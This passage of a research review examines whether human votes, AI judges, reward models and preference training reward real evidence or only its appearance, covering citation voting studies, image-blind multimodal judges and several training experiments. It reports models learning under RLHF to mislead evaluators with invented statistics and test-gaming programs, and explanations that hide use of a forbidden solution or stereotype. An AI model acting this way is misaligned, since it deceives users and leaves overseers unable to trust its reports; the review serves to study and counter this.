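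Three radiologists had separately rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing with it. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis, so checking each detail against the image would not catch every mistake.

### Expert audits of medical rationales

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, checked all three parts of its rationales for errors against the image and the journal's official explanation.

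GPT-4V answered 81.6 percent of the quizzes correctly and the physicians, without looking anything up, answered 77.8 percent correctly, a difference small enough to be chance. In 35.5 percent of GPT-4V's correct answers, at least one part of the rationale was flawed. The description of the image was flawed in 27.2 percent of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4 percent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 percent. In one case, GPT-4V identified malignant syphilis but did not identify two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, as coming from the same disease.

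The parts of the rationale that most need the image were therefore the least reliable, and a reader without the image couldn't have spotted many of these errors. The audit doesn't show that GPT-4V ignored the images, since a model can use an image and still misread it. Some of the flaws may be minor, because the guidelines let physicians mark a description as only partly correct if it missed small details. When a second physician reviewed 34 of the cases, the two physicians agreed only moderately about the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

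Physicians who answered more of the quizzes correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. Jin and colleagues suggest that finding flaws takes the same skill as answering the question. But each specialty had only one physician, so the pattern could also arise if GPT-4V wrote worse rationales in the specialties where physicians did well. If Jin and colleagues are right, the flaw rates are probably too low for some specialties, and ordinary raters would miss more flaws because they have neither the training nor an official explanation to compare against.

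A later audit, *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (2025), examined the quality of explanations on 227 exam questions with medical images. Like the earlier audit, it tested GPT-4V, so neither gives an error rate for the models people use in late 2026.

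## What records of human choices show

The physicians who audited GPT-4V were looking for errors and had the journal's official explanation for reference. People who vote between two chatbot answers usually have their own question and no instructions about what to reward, and their votes more closely resemble the data developers train on. Votes on answers with citations are a good test of whether people reward evidence or only its appearance, because readers may not be able to tell whether a citation supports its claim without opening the source.

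### How a regression reads votes

To infer what voters reward, researchers look for features that winning answers share. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that an answer's score depends both on the model that wrote it and on features of the text, such as its length:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, rescaled so that researchers can compare features with different units. The strengths and the coefficients γ are the values that make the recorded votes most probable. A feature with a coefficient of zero doesn't help predict votes. If the coefficient is 0.2 and the two models are equally strong, an answer that leads by one rescaled unit wins 55 percent of the time.

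The regression can control only for measured variables. Voters might never look at citations and simply prefer the answer that covers more of their question. That answer would make more claims, each with a citation, and some of those citations would be irrelevant. A regression on citation counts would then give irrelevant citations a positive coefficient, even though no voter noticed them. Controlling for length removes part of this confounding, but two answers of equal length can still differ in coverage. The strength terms remove average differences between models, but not differences between answers from the same model.

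### Irrelevant citations that won votes

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a public website for seven weeks in spring 2025. Visitors typed in a question, saw two answers with clickable citations from anonymous models with web search, and could vote at any time. The dataset has 12,652 votes and covers 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

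Longer answers won more often (coefficient 0.33), as did answers with more citations (0.21). The effect of citations was strongest for questions asking for analysis and not significant for those asking for practical guidance.

To test whether citations had to be right for raters to reward them, the researchers sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of question. They downloaded the cited pages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, each paired with the page it cited. Gemini then labelled each page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to its claim, and human experts checked some of the results. The researchers then added the number of claims of each type to the regression.

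The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between equally strong models, a one-unit lead in either type of citation would win 57 percent of votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though they may have been too rare for an effect to be detected.

Answers with more irrelevant citations won more votes, even though such citations only make a claim look supported. This is a direct sign that voters reward the appearance of evidence. A reward model trained on these votes would learn this pattern whatever the voters' reasons. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution to preference training would turn a reward gap of 0.27 into a 15-fold increase in the odds of the answer with more irrelevant citations.

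Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. They describe no adjustment for answer length in this regression, and longer answers contain more claims of every type. The "irrelevant" label also covers near misses, such as a claim that goes slightly beyond its source, and a reader might still find that source useful. If a unit is one standard deviation, 800 votes give each coefficient a standard error of at least 0.07, so the gap between 0.29 and 0.27 has a margin of error of at least 0.2. Voters might therefore moderately prefer supporting citations without the difference showing up in a sample this small. The finding that irrelevant citations went with more votes is better supported, since its coefficient of 0.27 is almost four times that minimum standard error.

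These votes don't show why any particular person voted as they did. The dataset has about one vote per user, too few to estimate an individual's preferences. The coefficient of 0.27 for irrelevant citations could mean that they sway everyone a little, that they sway a minority a lot, or that voters like the answers containing them for other reasons.

### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

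Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature. Their initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models in a pair received the same 30 excerpts from papers, and each wrote an answer with citations. The team then ran the same kind of regression, using o4-mini to label the citations in 3,000 sampled votes.

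| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| More citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (includes contradicting ones) |

In *SciArena*, irrelevant or contradicting citations hurt an answer about as much as supporting ones helped it. On the other site, irrelevant citations helped. The units may differ somewhat between the two sites, but this reversal is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

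Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena with more controls. They kept only pairs where both answers had citations and the voter chose a winner. Their regression lets the effects vary with the pair of models, the subject and the type of question, and adjusts for how much of an answer's content is missing from the other answer. They repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset in which 31 annotators who had or were working towards PhDs judged answers from two models. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for each standard deviation by which it leads in a feature, with 95 percent intervals.

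| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| More citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| More mismatched references | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| More unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

Researchers voting on SciArena favoured answers with varied sources but fewer citations overall. The effect of variety is fragile because its interval barely excludes zero, and the regression's intervals are probably too narrow. The regression has no term for the individual voter, so it counts votes by the same researcher as independent.

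A mismatched reference is a citation in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. Annotators can spot one without opening a source. The penalty therefore shows that they noticed mismatched references, which may be a sign of invented ones, but not that they checked claims against the cited papers.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement over the number of citations comes from differences in what the studies measured. Hou and colleagues measure variety by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. Four citations to four different papers score 2, and so do eight citations that cite each of those papers twice. Four citations to one paper score 0. With variety held constant, an answer with more citations tends to repeat its sources more. The negative coefficient on citation count may therefore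 mean that researchers dislike repetition. It doesn't imply that they would mark down an answer for citing one more relevant paper, because that would raise both the count and the variety, which have opposite effects.

The *SciArena* analysis supports this reading. Zhao and colleagues used votes from the same site but did not control for variety, and they found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations. The voters can hardly explain the change of sign, so the controls or the choice of votes probably do.

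In Search Arena, each model did its own searching, so a large number of citations could be a sign of a thorough search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9 percent of its comparisons when set to retrieve more material, against 57.6 percent on the medium setting. With more material, it also cited more sources and wrote longer answers. Citation counts on SciArena aren't confounded by search in this way, because both models worked from the same excerpts.

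Neither point explains why irrelevant citations helped on one site and hurt on the other. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether a source supports its claim, so their results have little bearing on this. Raters' expertise may well explain the difference. Citations on SciArena give authors and years, and a specialist may recognise that a paper is about something else without opening it. A visitor to Search Arena who asks about an unfamiliar topic has less knowledge to judge by. But the difference may also come from how the citations were labelled. Gemini compared single claims with whole web pages, while o4-mini judged whether a cited excerpt fitted what the answer attributed to it. Experts can also still have superficial preferences, as the large effect of length in ResearchQA shows.

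Access to sources is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because Search Arena's visitors could click on citations, just as the researchers could look up the cited papers. Neither set of votes has a published record of which voters opened which sources. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may judge citations by quick rules of thumb, and suggest tools that show annotators the relevant passage. SciArena let voters explain their choices in writing, and an analysis of those notes might show how often they had checked a paper.

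Whether people open a source probably matters more than whether they can. In controlled experiments, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that even random citations raised trust, and that trust was lower when people checked them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that incorrect and invented links also raised trust.

### The same model with and without a search engine

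A model that has read the right web page might write a better answer, and voters might prefer that answer even without seeing citations. Miroyan and colleagues tested this on a general chatbot site by turning off inline citations and having voters compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with and without web search. Their experiment is close to a comparison of cells B and D in the two-by-two design.

Voters preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, and declared 245 ties. The difference is small enough to be chance. Many questions on that site ask for code, stories or solutions to puzzles, for which a web search adds little. On questions that asked for a fact, voters preferred the version with search, with a p-value of 0.012. But the researchers had eight kinds of question to compare, and if search made no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one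 p-value that low would be about 9 percent.

The result for factual questions is encouraging but weak evidence that grounding improves an answer in ways people notice without citations. These voters could also look up a fact elsewhere, unlike someone with no access to an X-ray, and some may have known the answer already.

On Search Arena, where voters could see citations, Gemini without search lost to models with search by 90 votes to 126, with 99 ties. Some of those models came from other companies, so the result could reflect any combination of citations, better information and a better model.

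### Search engines that seemed most useful

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, compared how useful answers seemed with how accurate their citations were. They put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers. Annotators first rated how helpful and informative an answer was, from 1 to 5, and only then checked its citations. The usefulness ratings therefore reflect what annotators thought before the study required them to look at the evidence.

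| System | Perceived usefulness | Citations that support their statement | Statements fully supported by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Raters found YouChat the most useful of the four systems, although its citations fully supported only one in nine of its statements. Across the systems, the correlation between usefulness and citation accuracy was −0.96, but four systems are very little data. Even if the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would turn up about 4 percent of the time. The usefulness ratings also differ by less than a third of a point.

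Liu and colleagues suggest that annotators disliked answers that missed the point, and that unsupported statements did well because a system that departs from its sources has more freedom to address the question. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made its citations accurate but its answers less relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which an annotator would be right to find unhelpful. A model trained on such ratings would still learn to depart from its sources. A second usefulness rating, made after the annotators had checked the citations, would have shown how much citation errors mattered to them.

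### Which features of a rationale predict votes

Li and colleagues studied rationales, which argue from evidence rather than just cite it. They asked which qualities of rationales predict human votes, using 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and 80 from MT-Bench, a set of test questions. They chose questions that call for reasoning, mainly in mathematics and logic. Three language models scored each rationale on 12 attributes, and three of the researchers scored a random sample themselves. They trained a separate program to predict the winner from the scores, then used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs, to rank the attributes by influence.

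Two datasets and four sources of scores produced eight lists, each with the five most influential attributes. The table shows how often selected attributes appear in these lists.

| Attribute | Appearances in eight top-five lists |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 8 |
| Completeness | 7 |
| Informativeness | 7 (twice with a negative effect) |
| Plausibility | 5 |
| Consistency with the source | 2 (both with a negative effect) |
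| Faithfulness | 1 |
| Absence of hallucination | 0 |

Correctness ranks first, but voters can check mathematics or logic themselves because the question contains everything they need. This is closest to the condition in which raters have the evidence. The ranking could look quite different for explanations of an image voters can't see.

Plausibility appears in five lists, and faithfulness in only one. Voters may still care about faithfulness, because the language models scored it from the question and the rationale alone, without access to the computation that produced the answer, so their scores are guesses. The attributes also overlap. A rationale with an invented step is usually incorrect as well, and the prediction program may attribute most of the effect on votes to correctness. Still, the low ranks show that the available scores for faithfulness and hallucination added little to the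 prediction of votes, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use preference data to reward faithful rationales without hallucinations.

High scores may not make an explanation useful. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues (2022) compared explanations from a model that only wrote explanations with those from a model that also predicted the answer. Raters scored the explanation-only model higher for validity and factual correctness, but its explanations were no more useful to another model classifying the same items. The other model's explanations contained more invented details, and the researchers suggest that some of these gave the classifier helpful context. In this test, penalising ungrounded details was therefore not the same as choosing the most useful explanations. The models predate today's chatbots, and an explanation that helps a classifier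 may not help a person.

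## Automatic judges, reward models and training with the image removed

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have models do the rating. Language models labelled the citations in the Search Arena and SciArena studies, for example. They can also choose between two complete answers, and developers use these choices to compare and train models. If an automatic judge's ratings don't depend on the evidence, a model can be rated highly without using it.

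### Judges that had the image

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models that accept both images and text. Each model received an image, a question about it and two answers, and picked the better answer. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which its choice matched the human annotators' choice. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with 7,756 pairs. A second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, has 1,247 harder pairs.

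The image reliance score is the judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it.

| Judge | With image | Without | Image reliance score | Score on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 65.46% | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.92% | 64.94% | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-V-90B | 65.28% | 62.46% | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21% | 53.32% | 2.89 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 59.96% | −1.01 | 2.52 |
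| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 65.35% | 65.48% | −0.13 | 1.88 |

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.99 points, and two judges did slightly better without it. Zou and colleagues call the judges "nearly blind to images". The net change in accuracy alone can't establish that, because images might correct many verdicts and make almost as many others wrong. Something like this probably happened, since images helped every judge more on pairs where the annotators had preferred the less detailed answer.

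### A preference for detail

Zou and colleagues attribute the low scores to a preference for informative answers, meaning those that add explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, a question asked for the name of a park. One answer was that the image didn't show the name, and the other gave a name supposedly carved into a bench. The judge chose the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the image didn't show the name.

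To measure this preference, they had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers, without the image, and pick the more informative answer. Its picks matched those of human annotators for 91 and 94 of the 100 pairs they checked from each benchmark. They then split the pairs by whether the annotators had preferred the more informative answer:

Informativeness bias = accuracy when the preferred answer is the more informative one − accuracy when it is the less informative one

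GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 85.3 percent in the first group and 26.3 percent in the second, well below chance, for a bias of 59.0 points. By these figures, GPT-4o chose the more detailed answer in about 82 percent of all pairs, while the annotators chose it in about 68 percent. Always picking the more detailed answer would therefore have been right about 68 percent of the time, as often as Gemini-2.5-Pro (67.6 percent), the best of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested in their main comparison.

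Detailed answers tend to be longer, and earlier studies found that language-model judges favour longer answers. To separate the effect of detail from that of length, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or rewording its content, and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Length therefore seems to account for about a quarter of GPT-4o's bias. It could account for more, because the padded answer was usually the less detailed one, and padding makes an answer worse to read.

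### Why the measure can't clear human raters

Informativeness bias is calculated by treating the human choice as correct in every pair, so human accuracy is 100 percent in both groups and human bias is zero by definition. The annotators' 68 percent may mean that detailed answers are usually better, that people like detail for its own sake, or both. To find out, researchers would need a separate record of which answers were right, such as an expert check of every claim against the image.

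Annotators may make the same mistake as the judges. Zou and colleagues found many errors in the human labels of both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before running their tests. In one example, the question was how many flags are in a street scene. One answer was that there were too many to count, the other was 27, and the annotators had preferred 27. The researchers don't report how often the errors favoured detail. Because of the corrections, the benchmarks no longer record exactly what people chose.

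Labelling errors can make even a perfect judge look biased. Suppose the more detailed answer is really better in 75 percent of pairs, and annotators mislabel a random 10 percent. A perfect judge would agree with the labels in 96 percent of the pairs labelled in favour of detail but in only 75 percent of the rest, an apparent bias of 21 points. GPT-4o's bias is nearly three times that, and the corrections should have removed many of the errors, so labelling errors can't be the whole explanation.

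### Giving the judge a corrected answer

A model that can answer a question correctly may still misjudge other models' answers. One remedy is to have it write its own answer first and judge the others against that. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3 to 31.8 percent on pairs where the less detailed answer was better, but lowered it from 85.3 to 80.7 percent on the other pairs, because the judge rejected true details that its own answer had left out.

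Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, avoids this by building the reference from the candidate answers. The judge checks both answers against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes what the image doesn't support. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the image doesn't show which model it is. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called an anchor, and compares the original answers with it. For the one judge they timed, this roughly doubled the time per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

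| Judge | Overall accuracy | More detailed answer preferred | Less detailed answer preferred | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-V-90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
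| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |

Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.8 points across all eight judges and both benchmarks, but a large bias remains. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong more often than right when the annotators preferred the less detailed answer. In one failure, the anchor kept a figure of 5.2 million where the correct answer was 5,200 million. In another, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still chose the more detailed answer.

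All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. In the two-by-two design they count as raters who have the evidence, and again, having it didn't ensure that they checked it.

### Reward models that barely needed the image

A judge can at least write out an anchor before deciding. A reward model only outputs a score, and whatever it has learned to reward goes straight into training. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and trained them on three sets of preferences about images. The sets differ in where the preferences came from:

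| Dataset | Training questions | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | GPT-4V rated responses |
| POVID | 16,336 | The makers inserted false details into standard answers and labelled the altered versions as worse |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | People corrected the errors in models' responses |

The results show what reward models learn from these datasets, but they provide little evidence about what human raters like, because none of the datasets records people choosing between two finished answers. RLHF-V comes closest, because people decided what was wrong with the answers. A shortcut in VLFeedback reflects GPT-4V's verdicts, and one in POVID reflects how its makers inserted the errors.

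On test pairs from the same dataset, the reward models hardly needed the images:

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without | Without | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| With images | Without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by 1.2 points on average. A reward model that never received an image predicted GPT-4V's preferences in VLFeedback 85.4 percent of the time. GPT-4V may have judged largely by the text, as Zou and colleagues' judges did. But better models write in a recognisable way, so the wording could predict GPT-4V's preferences even if it had checked every image.

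The shortcuts failed on unfamiliar data. The reward models that had images were right 91.4 percent of the time on the dataset they were trained on, but only 68.1 percent of the time on the other two. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID but scored 47.8 percent on RLHF-V. POVID's inserted errors often come with descriptions unrelated to the question, so its reward model learned to penalize extra description, whereas Zou and colleagues' judges favored detail. The preferred response is also the longer one in only 31.5 percent of POVID's pairs, compared with 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's. A small training set wasn't the main cause of the failures, because a model trained on just 3,000 VLFeedback questions did almost as well on unfamiliar data as one trained on all 79,000 (78.8 versus 79.3 percent).

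### Measuring the shortcut and training against it

Li and colleagues tested how much a reward model with images depends on text by training a text-only version on the same data. They split an unfamiliar test set into pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong, then measured how much less accurate the model with images was on the second group. This drop, called shortcut-failure degradation, averaged 39.5 percentage points across the six combinations of training and test data and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5.

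Some of that gap would exist without any shortcut, because pairs that one model gets wrong are often harder for every model, and the twins started from identical weights. Dividing the pairs with a second model that also had the images would show how large the gap is when both models have them.

Their remedy is to train both models side by side and give more weight to pairs that the text-only model finds difficult:

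weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with the image)

If both models give the recorded choice a probability of 0.9, their losses (the negative logarithms of that probability) are equal and the weight is 0.5. If the text-only model gives it 0.3 while the other stays at 0.9, the weight rises to 0.92, so the pair counts for almost twice as much. If the text-only model gives it 0.95 and the other gives it 0.6, the weight drops to 0.09, so the pair does little to teach the model with images what the text already reveals.

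This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1 to 78.5 percent and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations. The change also made the reward models better at choosing answers. In one test, InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question and a reward model picked one. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. The ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. GPT-4o graded these answers, and its preference for detail may have affected the scores.

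### Preference training with the images removed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model, but models trained with it can learn the same shortcuts. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs about images. They repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers and checks them for invented content, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

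The finding is less striking because neither version had gained much. Ordinary DPO with images had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark, and another AI model supplied the preferences. It shows that the images added nothing measurable to this training, which could be due to the data as much as the method.

Wang and colleagues blame the method. DPO compares two responses to the same image, so a model can satisfy it by making the preferred kind of text more likely whatever the image shows. They add a comparison in which only the image changes. Write r(m, y) for the implicit reward of response y given image m:

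r(m, y) = β × log(probability of y under the trained model / probability of y under the starting model)

With σ for the Bradley-Terry function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the two losses are:

- Ordinary DPO: −log σ(r(image, preferred) − r(image, rejected))
- Conditional preference: −log σ(r(image, preferred) − r(crop, preferred))

The crop is a random piece covering less than 20 percent of the original image. If training makes the preferred response more likely by the same factor with the image as with the crop, the two rewards in the second loss cancel and the loss stays at log 2, or about 0.69. The model can lower this loss only by increasing the response's probability with the full image relative to its probability with the crop. A third term keeps the preferred response from becoming less likely than it was at the start, which ordinary DPO allows as long as the rejected response's probability falls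 further.

| Model | Training | Score (0–6) | Answers with invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 2.11 | 58% |
| | DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 57% |
| | DPO | 2.14 | 65% |
| | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% |

Domain experts who compared Bunny's answers after the two kinds of training preferred the ordinary DPO version in only 11 percent of cases. About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on Bunny came from questions that make a false assumption about the image, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Those questions are a good test of whether a model checks the image before it answers.

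Adding both the conditional loss and the third term to DPO raised Bunny's score to 2.96, compared with 2.50 for the conditional loss alone and 2.36 for the third term alone. Some of the improvement may come from the model saying less. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, the share of responses with invented content fell from 58.9 to 37.7 percent, but the share of real objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 74.1 to 67.4 percent. A model might also satisfy the conditional loss by recognising that an image is a crop, without checking any particular claim.

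Later results were less favourable to mDPO. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked the right image above three other photographs at once, chosen to differ from it in varied ways. They compared this method, MISP-DPO, with earlier ones on three models trained on RLHF-V. The table gives the average relative improvement over the untrained model on five benchmarks.

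| Model | DPO | mDPO | Three random images | MISP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +21.1% | +0.2% | +22.2% | +30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +3.9% | −1.2% | −0.4% | +5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +13.1% | +10.5% | +8.6% | +19.9% |

DPO beat mDPO on all three models. The researchers ran mDPO with its original settings, which differed from those of their own method, and they don't report how much results varied between training runs. Even so, DPO did much better here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, possibly because people had corrected specific errors in the RLHF-V responses. The study didn't train a version without images, so it doesn't show whether DPO used the images this time.

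### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

These experiments measure how training changes a model's answers, while Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how it affects the people who read them. The model either answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

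The researchers trained the question-answering model, based on Llama-2-7B, twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, which stood in for the few simple tests evaluators usually write.

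| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. One program passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests.

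The evaluators had the passage, but only three minutes to read it and decide. That is far too short for a passage of this length, so they could check a quotation but not the whole argument. The reward models may not have seen the passage at all, because the paper lists their inputs as the question, the options and the argument. But the list also omits the passage for the model in training, whose arguments quote from it, so the list may be incomplete.

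As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness. The models got better at both tasks without learning to persuade, and evaluators accepted wrong outputs far less often than after the other training. On the questions, however, rewarding only the answer didn't teach the models to explain. Their arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the training code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In the discussion under *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version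 of the critique, one commenter reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic.

If the bugs affected only the training, the evaluators' mistakes still show that a model optimised against a flawed reward can write arguments that mislead people who have the source but little time. It is now unclear whether ordinary preference training produces such a model.

### Explanations that hide a forbidden source

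Wen and colleagues' evaluators could in principle have found every error by checking the passage, but no passage or image shows how a model reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied what happens when raters care about the method but see only the text. In their "Math Book" test, Llama-3.1-8B solves algebra problems with a set of worked solutions in its prompt. The set includes the solution to the problem at hand, which the instructions forbid using. In "BiasQA", the model fills in "his" or "her" for a person with a stated profession, and the instructions forbid relying on stereotypes.

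To check whether the model used the forbidden cue, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The solution raised accuracy by 18.1 points, but the share of explanations that mentioned using it differed by only 1.6 points.

The reward model gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if the explanation admitted using the solution. A response that used the solution without admitting it therefore scored highest. The reward model cannot distinguish such a response from an honest one with the same wording, and Lang and colleagues' theorem rests on the same kind of limitation. When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent and admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. Much of the rise in accuracy was legitimate, because the advantage from having the solution in the prompt shrank from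 18.8 to 15.0 points. BiasQA gives clearer evidence of a problem, since stereotyped answers rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent and the effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model the missing information. They ran each prompt again without the cue and, depending on how the answer changed, added a sentence to the original response stating that the model had used the cue. One version added the sentence after any change, and the other only when the original answer was the one the cue pointed to and the new answer wasn't. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after DPO, where an explanation is unfaithful if the model needed the cue to reach the cued answer and the response didn't disclose this. The figures use majorities over 16 sampled responses and the larger of two reward models.

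| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| DPO, ordinary reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| DPO, admission added after any change | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| DPO, admission added only for cued answers | 32.5% | 11.7% |

The added sentence helped a lot on BiasQA and hardly at all on Math Book, possibly because the reward model still scored a correct answer with an admission above a wrong answer. With the smaller reward model, ordinary DPO also raised the share on Math Book but lowered it on BiasQA, from 14.1 to 9.8 percent, so preference training doesn't always make explanations less faithful.

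A developer could adapt the method to images by running each question again without the image and giving the reward model a warning when the answer stays the same. That warning would be less reliable, because a model can use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

### Rewarding consistency instead of approval

The ranking of responses used in preference training doesn't have to come from people or from a model that imitates them. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, ranked explanations by whether they support the model's own prediction. The task was to decide whether a hotel or product review is truthful or deceptive. In their example, GPT-4 cites a review's positive language as a reason to call it truthful and, when asked to defend the opposite verdict, as a reason to call it deceptive, so that explanation can't account for either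 verdict.

Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency, is the change in the log-odds of the prediction a when the model also reads the explanation e:

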